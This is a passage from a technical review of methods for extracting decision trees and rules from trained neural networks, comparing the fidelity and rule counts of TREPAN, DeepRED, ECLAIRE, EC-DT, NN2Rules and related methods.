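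Craven also measured fidelity after each new node, up to 31 nodes. On NETtalk, fidelity kept rising with tree size, so a user has to decide whether a few more points of fidelity justify reading a larger tree. On the promoter and telephone tasks, larger trees brought little improvement. Craven suggests that the promoter networks gave significant weight to many of the 57 DNA positions, which a decision tree cannot express concisely. But a promoter tree with a single M-of-N node had higher fidelity than much larger trees that tested one variable per node.

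### Where the tree and the network disagree

Craven looked at the disagreements more closely in two networks that other researchers had trained for their own purposes. One predicted changes in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. TREPAN's five-node tree agreed with it only about 80% of the time on whether the rate would rise or fall, and adding nodes did not help. But a simulated trader who followed the tree would have made almost the same profits and losses over the 216 test days as one who followed the network. Craven's explanation is that most of the network's predictions were close to zero, where a tiny difference turns "up" into "down". The tree matched the network better when the predicted movement was large.

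The other network controlled elevators in a simulated ten-storey building, deciding whether a car should stop at a floor or continue. A four-node tree agreed with it on 89.4% of decisions when all the traffic was downward, as in the data TREPAN had learned from. Under two traffic patterns that included upward trips, fidelity was 90.8% and 91.9%. Most disagreements came when the network rated the two actions as nearly equal. In both cases, the fidelity figure understates how good the tree is for most practical purposes, because it counts a disagreement over a near-tie the same as one over a clear-cut decision.

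### When the artificial inputs are unrealistic

TREPAN draws each variable separately, which can produce combinations that never occur. Suppose half the patients in a dataset are women and one woman in ten is pregnant, so that 5% of all patients are pregnant. If TREPAN draws sex and pregnancy independently, 2.5% of its artificial patients will be pregnant men. The network will still classify them, and TREPAN may use nodes to describe those classifications. This can leave fewer nodes for the real patients, but it doesn't inflate the reported fidelity, which Craven and Shavlik measured on real examples.

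The thesis version partly corrects for this by re-estimating the distributions from the training examples that reach a node, if they differ enough from the distributions higher up in the tree. For example, once the tree has split on sex, TREPAN would no longer generate examples of pregnant men. In Craven's experiments, however, this made almost no difference to fidelity.

Whether to use artificial inputs at all mattered more. Without them, fidelity was clearly lower on the heart, NETtalk and promoter tasks, and about the same on protein coding and voting. On the telephone task, fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95% when Craven left them out. He attributed this to the artificial inputs not reflecting known dependencies among that task's variables. Drawing inputs evenly from the whole input space reduced fidelity further on the telephone task, and also reduced it on the heart data and NETtalk.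 TREPAN's queries are therefore most useful when real examples are scarce and the variables are fairly independent. When there is plenty of real but unlabelled data, Craven suggests having the network classify that instead.

### What later methods changed

Boz (2002), in *Extracting decision trees from trained neural networks*, argued that M-of-N conditions suit only problems with an M-of-N structure, and that they can make trees very complex on ordinary problems with many variables. His method, DecText, instead uses conditions on single variables, as C4.5 does. It also prunes the tree to find the simplest version with the highest fidelity.

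Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also use single-variable conditions, but they mainly change how the artificial inputs are generated. They model the training data as a mixture of clusters, each with its own average and spread for every variable. Variables are still independent within each cluster, but the mixture can capture some of the relationships between variables. In the example above, one cluster could contain only men, none of them pregnant. At every node, the algorithm draws new inputs from this mixture that satisfy the conditions on the path to that node.

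Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, their tree converges to the one that the same step-by-step procedure would build with unlimited queries. This guarantee covers only sampling error, and even the tree built with unlimited queries may describe the network poorly if the size limit is too low. In experiments, their trees had higher fidelity than those of CART, a standard tree program, on all 12 combinations of dataset and model, though often by a small margin. For a neural network that classified breast tumours, their tree had an F-score of 0.956, compared with 0.949 for CART's.

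More samples also made the trees more repeatable. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same model of diabetes risk and compared them node by node. The share of corresponding nodes with identical conditions rose from 52% with 2,000 samples per node to 67% with 20,000. The shares were only 22% and 25% for an older method that draws inputs from the same mixture but discards those that don't reach the node. Even with 20,000 samples, a third of the nodes would probably look different in another extraction, so a reader should be careful about drawing conclusions from any one of them.

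Such a tree can still expose an important pattern in a model. The diabetes model (a random forest, which combines many decision trees) rated some patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low-risk if they had one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician who examined the tree suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might also have advised them on diabetes. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the pattern was present in both the model and the data. To test the tree's comprehensibility directly, they also had 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning answer questions about it.

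In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2025) study how many queries are enough to guarantee a given fidelity, a problem Craven had left open. They extracted trees from BERT-type language models, which fill in missing words, to find out when the models would choose "she" or "he" for a person with a given occupation, birthplace and period of birth. They calculate that being 90% sure of at least 80% fidelity takes 132 sample sentences for a three-node tree and 329 for an 18-node tree, provided that the tree matches the model on every sentence in the sample. Their template allows only 360 different sentences, so they could have checked them all.

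Their guarantee also assumes that some tree of the kind considered matches the model perfectly, which is often in doubt. It requires all the inputs to come from one fixed distribution, whereas TREPAN draws from a different distribution at every node. Ozaki and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to that kind of sampling for future work.

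## Why do rules multiply when a network has several layers?

Decompositional methods have to combine each layer's rules with those of the next, so each extra layer can multiply the number of rules. Black-box methods such as TREPAN work the same way however many layers a network has.

### From one hidden layer to several

CRED, which Sato and Tsukimoto introduced in 2001, uses decision trees to describe networks with one hidden layer. It doesn't need hidden units to be nearly on or off, as many earlier decompositional methods did, because a tree can put a threshold at any value. CRED runs the training examples through the network, records the values of the hidden units, and uses C4.5 to learn a tree that predicts the output from them. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016), in *DeepRED*, give an example in which this tree yields one rule for class 1, with conditions on two hidden units:

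- IF h₂ > 0.5 AND h₁ ≤ 0.6 THEN class 1

CRED then learns another tree for each of these conditions, this time from the network's inputs. In the example, i₀ is a number and i₁ is one of the letters a, b and c. The tree for the first condition yields three rules:

- IF i₀ > 0.5 THEN h₂ > 0.5
- IF i₀ ≤ 0.5 AND i₁ = a THEN h₂ > 0.5
- IF i₀ ≤ 0.5 AND i₁ = b THEN h₂ > 0.5

A master's thesis by Zilke, *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, completes the example. Suppose the only rule for the second condition is IF i₀ ≤ 0.4 THEN h₁ ≤ 0.6. Joining it to each of the three rules above gives three candidates for class 1. The first is impossible, since i₀ cannot be both above 0.5 and at most 0.4. In the other two, "i₀ ≤ 0.5" adds nothing to "i₀ ≤ 0.4". After these deletions, two rules remain:

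- IF i₀ ≤ 0.4 AND i₁ = a THEN class 1
- IF i₀ ≤ 0.4 AND i₁ = b THEN class 1

DeepRED extends CRED to any number of hidden layers. It first learns decision trees that describe the output in terms of the last hidden layer, then trees that describe each condition on that layer in terms of the layer before, and so on back to the inputs. It learns only one tree for a condition that appears in several rules, and it ignores hidden units that no tree uses. It then merges the rules one layer at a time, starting from the output, and deletes impossible rules and redundant conditions after each merge.

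### How substitution multiplies the rules

Suppose the rule for a class has three conditions on the last hidden layer, and four rules describe each condition, each with three conditions on the layer before. A merged rule combines one of the four rules for each of the original three conditions, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 merged rules, with up to nine conditions each.

If there is another hidden layer below, each of the nine conditions again has four alternatives. Every one of the 64 rules then turns into as many as 4⁹ = 262,144 rules, which makes about 16.8 million in total, with up to 27 conditions each. In general, if r rules with c conditions describe each condition, then k substitutions turn one rule into as many as

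r^(c + c² + … + cᵏ)

Before any substitution, the same description is much smaller. It has one rule for the class, 12 rules for that rule's three conditions, and 144 rules for the 36 conditions in those 12 rules, for a total of 157 rules with three conditions each. But most of them mention hidden units, which mean nothing to a reader. DeepRED removes the hidden units by writing out every combination of alternatives as a separate rule.

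Many of the combinations are impossible because rules from the same tree exclude each other. If a hidden condition appears twice in a merged rule, both occurrences must use the same alternative. Zilke found that deleting impossible rules and redundant conditions drastically reduced computing time and memory, but the number of rules still grows exponentially in the worst case.

Errors can also build up, because each tree only approximates the condition it describes. If the rules for each of three conditions are right on 97% of inputs, and their errors are independent, all three are right on about 91%. Another layer adds more errors, although a mistake about one condition doesn't always change the final class.

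### DeepRED's tests

Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five networks. One distinguished a single handwritten digit from the others in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, and another recognised letters from 16 measurements. Two had learned artificial tasks, artif-I and artif-II. The fifth computed XOR on eight on/off inputs, giving class 1 when an odd number of them were on. They varied the size of the trees, the amount of training data and the number of inputs removed beforehand, and stopped any run that needed more than 24 hours or 10,000 megabytes of memory.

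| Network | Inputs | Units in each hidden layer | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10, 5 | 4 of 21 |
| Letter | 16 | 40, 30 | 26 of 36 |
| artif-I | 5 | 10, 5 | 11 of 36 |
| artif-II | 5 | 10, 5 | 23 of 36 |
| XOR | 8 | 8, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 12 of 12 |

Although these networks are small, 65 of the 141 runs (about 46%) hit one of the limits. Of these, 54 ran out of memory, always while merging rules. The other 11 ran out of time, mostly because C4.5 was slow on large training sets. One MNIST run produced a rule set with 275,104 rules but ran out of time while calculating its fidelity.

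DeepRED could process the MNIST network only after the researchers had removed some of its inputs. They borrowed a pruning technique that removes inputs one by one, starting with the least important, until the network's accuracy falls by a chosen amount. In a preliminary experiment on an MNIST network, Zilke removed 204 of the 784 inputs this way and lost less than 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. In the main tests, allowing a 5% loss of accuracy reduced the number of conditions in every case the researchers could compare. Pruning had no consistent effect on fidelity. On artif-I the 10% setting gave the highest fidelity and the shortest rules, but on MNIST it made fidelity much worse.

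On MNIST, a simple black-box baseline reached about 94% fidelity with only eight conditions, while DeepRED needed 120,426 for the same fidelity. The baseline was a C4.5 decision tree learned from the training inputs and the network's outputs for them. DeepRED's other reported result was a single rule with one condition, which had 87% fidelity.

The results on the artificial tasks were mixed. In artif-I, an input belongs to the first class if any of these rules applies:

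- IF x₁ = x₂
- IF x₁ > x₂ AND x₃ > 0.4
- IF x₃ > x₄ AND x₄ > x₅ AND x₂ > 0

DeepRED produced four rules with 12 conditions and about 93% fidelity, while a comparable baseline tree had 35 rules, 265 conditions and about 92% fidelity. In artif-II, however, the third rule is IF x₅ > 0.8, which a tree can express easily, and the baseline was both more faithful and more concise than DeepRED.

Zilke and colleagues suggest that DeepRED did well on artif-I because it could use the network's inner structure. However, they removed x₄ and x₅ before extracting the four rules, but removed no inputs for the baseline. DeepRED's rules therefore leave out the third rule. That rule alone determines the class of about 7% of inputs, which is roughly the share on which DeepRED's rules differ from the network's output. The baseline may have used many of its 265 conditions to approximate that rule. A fair test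 would give both methods the same inputs.

### What DeepRED gained on XOR

Looking inside the network succeeded most clearly on the eight-input XOR task. DeepRED learned from 150 of the 256 possible inputs and matched the network on all 106 others, while the baseline never did better than chance.

DeepRED could do this because the network calculates XOR in pairs. It combines x₁ with x₂, x₃ with x₄ and so on, and then combines the results. A tree for one pair needs examples of only four combinations, whatever the other inputs are. For XOR with four inputs, the examples 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 would be enough because they contain every combination of each pair. The baseline would need all 16 possible inputs.

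Zilke and colleagues built this network by hand, so it had hidden layers that matched the steps of the calculation. Ordinary training may not produce such a convenient structure. The baseline was also at a disadvantage because it could not ask the network about new inputs, as TREPAN does. With only 256 possible inputs, a black-box method could simply have asked about all of them. (Zilke had found a working TREPAN program, but used C4.5 as the baseline.)

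The extracted rules are perfectly faithful but hardly readable. There are 128 of them with eight conditions each, 1,024 conditions in total, and they list every input pattern that has an odd number of ones. Rules that refer only to the inputs cannot do better, because changing any single input changes the answer. If the rules may also refer to intermediate results, seven two-input XORs can describe the function. Each XOR needs two rules with two conditions each and a default, which makes 28 conditions in total.

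### Substituting whole rules

*REM* (Shams, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) presents REM-D, a method developed as part of a system for classifying breast cancers. REM-D works like DeepRED, but it uses C5.0, a faster successor to C4.5, and substitutes rules as soon as it extracts them, which saves memory. It still replaces one condition at a time, so its running time remains exponential in the worst case.

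ECLAIRE replaces whole rules instead. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, describe an algorithm that works as follows:

1. For each hidden layer, learn a tree that predicts the network's class from the values of that layer's units, and convert the tree into rules.
2. For each of these rules, mark every training example as "true" if all the rule's conditions hold and "false" otherwise.
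3. Learn a second tree that predicts this mark from the network's inputs. Each path that ends in "true" becomes a rule for the class of the original rule.
4. Put the rules from all the layers together. To classify an input, let the rules that apply to it vote, and use a default class if none applies.

In the earlier calculation, a rule with three conditions became 64 rules because each condition had its own four alternatives. ECLAIRE would learn one tree for the three conditions together. If that tree has four paths to "true", it gives four rules. If a second hidden-layer rule needs five, the total is nine, because the numbers are added instead of multiplied. A deeper network doesn't require further substitutions, since each of these trees goes directly from a hidden layer to the inputs.

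Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prove that the running time is polynomial. With C5.0, it grows no faster than d × N³ × m for a network with d hidden layers, N training examples and at most m units in a layer. Doubling the number of layers doubles this bound, while doubling the number of examples multiplies it by eight. A tree learned from N examples has at most N leaves, which limits each hidden layer to N² rules. For 1,000 examples, that still allows a million rules per layer, so the limit does little to ensure that anyone could read the result.

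ECLAIRE is faster partly because it uses each hidden layer separately instead of following the network's calculation from layer to layer. Each layer serves to divide the examples into groups that might be easier to describe. The rules are also harder to use than one would expect from their number, because a reader has to find all the rules that apply to an input and count their votes, rather than follow a single path as in an ordinary decision tree.

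### Does looking inside the network help?

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks. The first is a variant of XOR with ten inputs between 0 and 1, in which the class is 1 if exactly one of the first two inputs is above 0.5. Metabric-ER and Metabric-Hist are about predicting breast cancer subtypes from the activity of roughly 1,000 genes. MAGIC and MiniBooNE come from particle physics, and Letters has 26 classes, one for each capital letter. The comparison includes a version of DeepRED with C5.0, and a black-box baseline that learns a C5.0 tree from the network's answers to the training examples. The table gives fidelity, with the average number of rules in brackets:

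| Task | DeepRED variant | REM-D | ECLAIRE | Black-box tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR variant | 88.1% (9,150) | 88.2% (3,337) | 91.4% (87) | 53.0% (1) |
| Metabric-ER | 92.3% (4,141) | 92.3% (1,573) | 94.7% (48) | 93.0% (22) |
| Metabric-Hist | 89.3% (599) | 89.4% (71) | 89.4% (30) | 89.3% (13) |
| MAGIC | 81.0% (5,143) | 81.1% (3,617) | 87.4% (396) | 85.4% (58) |
| MiniBooNE | 86.4% (263) | 87.3% (1,183) | 94.6% (1,485) | 94.1% (151) |
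| Letters | 4.1% (16,203) | 4.0% (13,144) | 55.7% (1,219) | 60.3% (468) |

(The researchers chose the minimum sample size for splitting a tree node by looking at results on the test data, so all of these fidelity figures are probably a little too high.)

ECLAIRE is better than the DeepRED variant and REM-D, the two methods that replace one condition at a time. It produces fewer rules on five of the six tasks, with at least equal fidelity on all of them. The other two produce fewer rules on MiniBooNE, but only because they could not finish within six hours unless the researchers pruned their trees heavily. Their rule counts also vary widely. On the XOR task, the DeepRED variant averages 9,150 rules with a standard deviation of about 16,000 across five splits of the data, while ECLAIRE averages 87 with a standard deviation of 16. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to decision trees'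 sensitivity to their training data. When a method multiplies the sizes of several trees, small differences in the data can produce very different numbers of rules.

The comparison with the black-box tree is less favourable. On the XOR variant, looking inside the network helps a great deal. Neither of the two relevant inputs predicts the class by itself, so C5.0 finds no useful first condition and returns only a default class. Some hidden units presumably respond to combinations of the two inputs, and ECLAIRE can use those units to build its rules.

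Even there, ECLAIRE's description of the network is far from the best possible. Two rules with two conditions each, plus a default, define the task exactly. Because the network was 96.6% accurate on test examples, those two rules would agree with it on 96.6% of them. ECLAIRE produced 87 rules that agreed with it on 91.4%.

On the other tasks, ECLAIRE gains little or no fidelity over the black-box tree and always has more rules. On MiniBooNE it gains half a percentage point with almost ten times as many rules, and it takes about 49 minutes, compared with a minute and a half for the tree. On Metabric-Hist the fidelities are practically the same, but fidelity is a poor guide there because 91% of the patients belong to one class. AUC measures how well a classifier separates the two classes, and a classifier that ignores its inputs scores 50%. ECLAIRE's AUC on Metabric-Hist is 77.4% and the black-box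 tree's is 72.5%, so looking inside the network may have helped with the rarer class.

ECLAIRE does worse than the black-box tree on Letters. The researchers suggest that with 26 classes, each hidden-layer rule applies to few examples, so the second tree has to learn to recognise rare cases. The choice of tree program mattered more than whether the method used the network's hidden layers. When they replaced C5.0 with CART, ECLAIRE's fidelity rose to 85.3% with 3,706 rules, and the black-box tree's rose to 85.2% with 1,094. Giving ECLAIRE the original inputs as an extra layer raised its fidelity to 88.8%, but also increased the number of rules to about 4,800.

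Many of ECLAIRE's rules seem unnecessary. On MiniBooNE, using half the training data roughly halved the number of rules and the running time, and lowered fidelity by less than half a percentage point. The researchers could also drop the least reliable quarter of the hidden-layer rules with little loss.

None of these experiments compares a decompositional method with a black-box method that queries the network on new inputs. Both baselines learn only from the training examples, and in Craven's experiments TREPAN's artificial inputs clearly improved fidelity on several tasks. The results show that hidden layers can help when training examples are scarce and no single input is informative, but extra queries might help there too.

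### More recent methods

Later work has produced much shorter rule sets. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, compare ECLAIRE with CGXplain, a 2023 method based on linear programming, and with their own method, NeuroLogic. The table again gives fidelity, with the number of rules in brackets:

| Task | ECLAIRE | CGXplain | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR variant | 91.4% (87) | 92.4% (3.6) | 90.3% (10.8) |
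| Metabric-ER | 94.7% (48.3) | 94.7% (5.9) | 92.7% (5.8) |
| Metabric-Hist | 89.4% (30) | 89.1% (5.2) | 92.0% (3.6) |
| MAGIC | 87.4% (392) | 91.5% (7.4) | 90.8% (6.0) |

On MAGIC, CGXplain has higher fidelity than ECLAIRE with about one fiftieth as many rules. Most of ECLAIRE's rules on this task are therefore a product of the extraction method rather than the network.

NeuroLogic uses only one layer, the last hidden layer in these tests, instead of going through them all. For each class, it finds the units whose values best separate that class from the others and turns each into a condition by setting a threshold on its value. It records which combinations of these conditions occur in that class's examples, then uses a decision tree to reduce them to a shorter set of rules. A separate step describes each hidden condition in terms of the inputs.

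That last step makes NeuroLogic's rule counts hard to compare with the others. If its six rules for MAGIC have conditions on hidden units, substituting a tree for each condition would multiply the rules again, as in CRED. Geng and colleagues also report much shorter rules for NeuroLogic than for ECLAIRE, but this comparison seems mistaken. They give the average length of ECLAIRE's rules on MAGIC as 1,513 conditions, while Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give it as 3.8. With 396 rules, an average of 3.8 makes about 1,513 conditions in total.

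*Bern2Edge* (2026) derives rules from the shape of a network's activation functions instead of learning trees. The method requires a network whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials learned during training.

*xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) avoids the multiplication by leaving out the substitution. Like DeepRED, it learns trees for each layer from the layer before, but it keeps the results as a logic program in which rules can refer to the conclusions of other rules. In the earlier calculation, this would keep the 157 rules instead of expanding them into 16.8 million. Trieu and Son state that the program grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

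They tested the method on the XOR variant and on a harder version with three relevant inputs, using networks with a single hidden layer. On the first task, their best program was 94% accurate, compared with 96.3% for its network. They call the relation between these two accuracies "fidelity", but it doesn't measure how often the program and the network give the same output. With those accuracies, the two outputs could differ on between 2.3% and 9.7% of the examples.

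Trieu and Son acknowledge that such a program might be hard to inspect by eye. They instead used it to estimate how much each hidden unit contributes to the output. On the harder task, only a few of the 128 units seemed to matter, so they trained a new network with ten. It was 92.1% accurate, compared with 91.9% for the original.

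## How long is a rule set that matches the network on every input?

DeepRED, ECLAIRE and TREPAN all produce rules that disagree with the network on some inputs. For a network of ReLU units, however, an exact translation into rules always exists, because the network consists of linear pieces. Take a small network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

It gives class 1 if h₁ + h₂ is above 0.5. A ReLU unit is either off, with the value 0, or on, in which case it passes on its weighted sum unchanged. Once we know which units are on, we can therefore write the output as an ordinary weighted sum of the inputs:

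| h₁ | h₂ | When this happens | h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x₁ > x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
| off | on | x₂ > x₁ | x₂ − x₁ |
| off | off | x₁ = x₂ | 0 |
| on | on | never | – |

This gives two rules, with class 0 as the default:

- IF x₁ − x₂ > 0.5 THEN class 1
- IF x₂ − x₁ > 0.5 THEN class 1

The rules match the network for all values of x₁ and x₂. If both inputs are 0 or 1, they compute XOR.

Deeper networks work the same way. Once we fix which first-layer units are on, the weighted sum of every second-layer unit is again linear in the inputs, and so on up to the output. Each combination of on and off units corresponds to one flat-sided region of the input space, and the network is linear inside that region.

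Several papers state this result in terms of trees. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M units can represent a tree with linear conditions and 2ᴹ leaves. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) extends the equivalence to any activation function, although a curve such as the logistic has no finite set of linear pieces. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves the equivalence for feedforward ReLU networks and identifies finding and storing all the regions as the practical difficulty.

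Exact translations also exist in other formal languages. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) uses networks that correspond to formulas in Łukasiewicz logic, where a statement can be partly true. If every unit meets a certain condition, the formula represents the network exactly.

### Trees with linear conditions

In *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) turn the argument above into an algorithm called EC-DT. It takes the hidden units one at a time, starting with the first layer, and gives each a level in the tree that tests whether its weighted sum is above zero. If the sum is above zero, the algorithm substitutes it into the next layer. Otherwise, it sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero. Every path through the tree becomes a rule, and the algorithm deletes any rule whose conditions contradict each other.

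The researchers tested EC-DT on networks with two hidden layers of five units each. As a black-box comparison, they trained C5.0 on the networks' outputs to produce trees with single-variable conditions. The last two tasks in this selection come from a network that steers a simulated sheepdog. The average number of conditions per rule is in brackets.

| Task | C5.0 fidelity | C5.0 rules | EC-DT rules |
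|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 96.5% | 8.9 (2.1) | 11.4 (11) |
| Skin colour | 91.9% | 48.3 (2.6) | 28.9 (11) |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 84.9% | 86.4 (6.7) | 109.9 (11) |
| Collecting sheep | 94.2% | 791 (5.0) | 232 (9) |
| Driving sheep | 92.7% | 1,098 (5.3) | 282 (9) |

EC-DT had 100% fidelity on all five tasks. On three of them, it also needed fewer rules than C5.0, because linear conditions can follow slanted boundaries.

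Each EC-DT rule is much harder to read than a C5.0 rule, however. One C5.0 rule classifies a patch of an image as skin if blue is above 92, green is at most 157 and red is above 231. An EC-DT rule for the same task has 11 conditions, one of which is 0.69 × blue − 0.49 × green + 0.24 × red > −5.68. Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing the regions on a colour map instead, which works for a task with three inputs but not for one with 30.

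The rule counts are probably too low to cover every input. The breast cancer data has 30 measurements, so the five weighted sums in the first layer can normally take any combination of signs. That layer alone should then produce 32 regions, each needing at least one rule, but the reported average is 11.4 rules. Nguyen and colleagues pruned their trees, which may have removed rules for regions without data. They measured the 100% fidelity on test examples or, for the sheepdog, on random inputs.

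Giving up a little fidelity makes the description much shorter. The same paper presents Extended C-Net, which uses C5.0 to describe the output in terms of the last hidden layer and then rewrites the conditions as linear conditions on the inputs. For collecting sheep, it reached 99.5% fidelity with 137 rules averaging 3.7 conditions each, about a quarter of the total conditions in the exact version.

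Computing time limits EC-DT more than the length of its rules does. On the Higgs data, building the whole tree took 1.94 seconds for a network with 10 hidden units, 34 minutes for 20 units and 24 days for 30. Each additional ten units multiplied the time by about a thousand, as expected if each unit doubles the work. At that rate, 40 units would take about 67 years. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that EC-DT is "only useful for small networks". For larger ones, they suggest extracting only the rule that applies to a particular input, which takes a few milliseconds because the input determines which units are on.

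### How many regions actually occur

Doubling with every unit is the worst case. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit divides the plane along a straight line, and n lines create at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. Thirty units therefore create at most 466 regions, although there are about a billion combinations of on and off. With 30 inputs, all of these combinations can occur.

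In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) use linear programming to check whether any input can reach a branch before adding it to the tree. They prove that the tree's size grows only polynomially with layer width if the numbers of inputs, outputs and layers stay fixed. But the exponent in their bound is the number of inputs times the number of layers, so the guarantee is of little use for a network that takes images as input.

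Chang and colleagues converted networks that drive a simulated car up a hill (two inputs) or balance a pole on a cart (four inputs) into trees, each in less than a minute. One of the car networks had 64 hidden units. The trees were meant for proving that the controllers would reach their goals, not for reading. The proofs ran up to 21 times faster on the trees for the car and up to twice as fast for the pole.

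Checking an extracted rule set is difficult for a similar reason. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm proves that deciding whether a rule holds for a ReLU network on every input is co-NP-complete. One can quickly confirm a counterexample, but no known method can always rule out counterexamples in polynomial time. If we fix which units are on, linear programming settles the question quickly, but there may be exponentially many combinations of units. Allowing only single-variable conditions doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case.

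### Exact rules with ordinary conditions

*NN2Rules* produces exact rules without linear conditions. It requires inputs that take one of a few values, such as "red" or "yellow", so numbers have to be divided into ranges first. The paper's example is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe:

h₁ = ReLU(4 × red + yellow + small + 2 × medium + 2 × big − 5)

h₂ = ReLU(3 × red + 2 × yellow + 2 × small + 3 × medium + 3 × big − 5)

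Each word stands for 1 if it applies to the tomato and 0 otherwise. The tomato counts as ripe if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is at least zero.

For a yellow tomato, the sum in h₁ is at most 1 + 2 − 5 = −2, and the sum in h₂ is at most 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. Both units are therefore 0 whatever the size, and the tomato is unripe. For a red tomato, both units are 0 if it is small and 1 if it is medium or big. The final sum is then −1 for small tomatoes and 1 for the others, which gives two rules, with "unripe" as the default:

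- IF colour = red AND size = medium THEN ripe
- IF colour = red AND size = big THEN ripe

In larger networks, the algorithm has to combine the rules for many units, and DeepRED's rules multiply at this step. NN2Rules limits this growth by always listing the variables in the same order. Two rules are then compatible only if one begins with the other, so combining two lists of n rules gives at most 2n rules instead of n². The disadvantage is that this splits rules into several narrower ones. If the network called every big tomato ripe, the list would need one rule for big red tomatoes and another for big yellow ones. The length of the list is therefore an upper bound on the number of rules an exact description needs, and a lower bound requires a different kind of argument.

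The researchers trained networks with only six units in the first hidden layer and three in the second. Each network predicted whether a person in census data earns more than $50,000 a year (Adult Income), whether a woman uses contraception, whether a nursery school admits a child, or whether a car is acceptable to a buyer. The rules describe only the positive class. The table compares the length of the exact list with the number of possible inputs and with the number of distinct positive training examples, each of which could be memorised as a rule. The short list keeps only the rules that apply to at least one training example.

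| Task | Possible inputs | Positive examples | Exact list | Short list | Fidelity of short list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 108,864 | 1,793 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 344 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 6,663 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 414 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% |

On Adult Income, a network with nine hidden units needs 12,802 rules, about seven times as many as memorising the positive examples would take. Nine units have at most 512 combinations of on and off, so 512 rules with linear conditions would be enough. The remaining rules come from cutting slanted regions into pieces that ordinary conditions can describe, and from the fixed order of the variables.

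About 96% of those rules apply to no training example. They describe the network's output for combinations of inputs, such as age and occupation, that the training data doesn't contain. Leaving them out lowers fidelity on test data by less than one percentage point. Matching the network on every input therefore takes far more rules here than matching it closely on realistic inputs.

Some exact lists are shorter. On Nursery, a network of the same size needs only 280 rules, while memorisation would take 6,663. Few people would want to read 280 rules, but the difference from Adult Income shows that the length doesn't depend only on the number of units.

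### Fidelity on the network's mistakes

An exact list reproduces all the network's mistakes. *NN2Rules* also reports how often approximate descriptions do so. One of these is a surrogate tree learned from the network's answers to the training examples:

| Task | Tree, all test examples | Tree, mistakes only | Short list, all test examples | Short list, mistakes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 94.9% | 85.5% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
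| Contraception | 93.6% | 90.4% | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 98.4% | 87.5% | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 95.1% | 38.5% | 94.5% | 53.8% |

Fidelity is lower on the network's mistakes in every case, which matters to an auditor who wants to know why the network goes wrong. The most striking figure, the tree's 38.5% on Cars, rests on very little data. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 346 cars on which the network made 13 mistakes, of which the tree matched five and the short list seven, a difference of two cars. A 95% confidence interval for five out of 13 runs from about 14% to 68%, so the exact rate is uncertain, but even the top of that interval is well below the tree's fidelity of about 95% on the whole test set. If these numbers are right, the tree disagreed with the network on 17 cars in total, and eight of those were among the 13 mistakes.

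The paper calls this tree TREPAN, but it is a simplified version without TREPAN's artificial inputs. Including them might have made the results better or worse.

The Nursery results show more clearly that overall fidelity can mislead. The tree and the short list score almost the same on all test examples, but judging by the percentages, the tree matched 28 of the network's roughly 32 mistakes and the short list only 17. On the 15 or so that the short list missed, the network gave the positive class because of rules that no training example had triggered, and the short list omits exactly those rules.

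### Error and complexity, layer by layer

Exact lists are out of reach for most larger networks, but one can still measure how much error remains at each level of complexity. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, do this for one layer at a time. For each unit, they look for the M-of-N rule R with the smallest loss:

L(R) = E(R) + β × C(R)

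E(R) is the share of examples on which the rule and the unit disagree. C(R) is the complexity of the rule on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how heavily complexity counts. To calculate C(R), they write the M-of-N rule out as plain conjunctions, count the conditions, and divide the logarithm of that number by its largest possible value for the unit's number of inputs:

C(R) = log(M × (N choose M)) ÷ log(largest possible count)

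The 3-of-5 rule from the section on reading weights has 30 conditions when written out, although it looks short in M-of-N form. No M-of-N rule on five inputs is longer when written out, so the 3-of-5 rule has a complexity of 1.

The search has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold for the unit so that being above or below it says as much as possible about the network's final answer.
2. Choose a threshold for each of the unit's inputs in the same way, so that it says as much as possible about the unit. Negate the condition if the weight is negative.
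3. Sort the conditions by the size of their weights.
4. For every N, take the first N conditions, try every M, and keep the rule with the smallest loss.

Sorting reduces the number of candidates from exponential to roughly the square of the number of inputs, but the search can miss the best rule when inputs are correlated.

Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, gives an example from a network that classifies pictures of clothing. The unit looks at a patch of 25 pixels:

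| Rule | Conditions when written out | Complexity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
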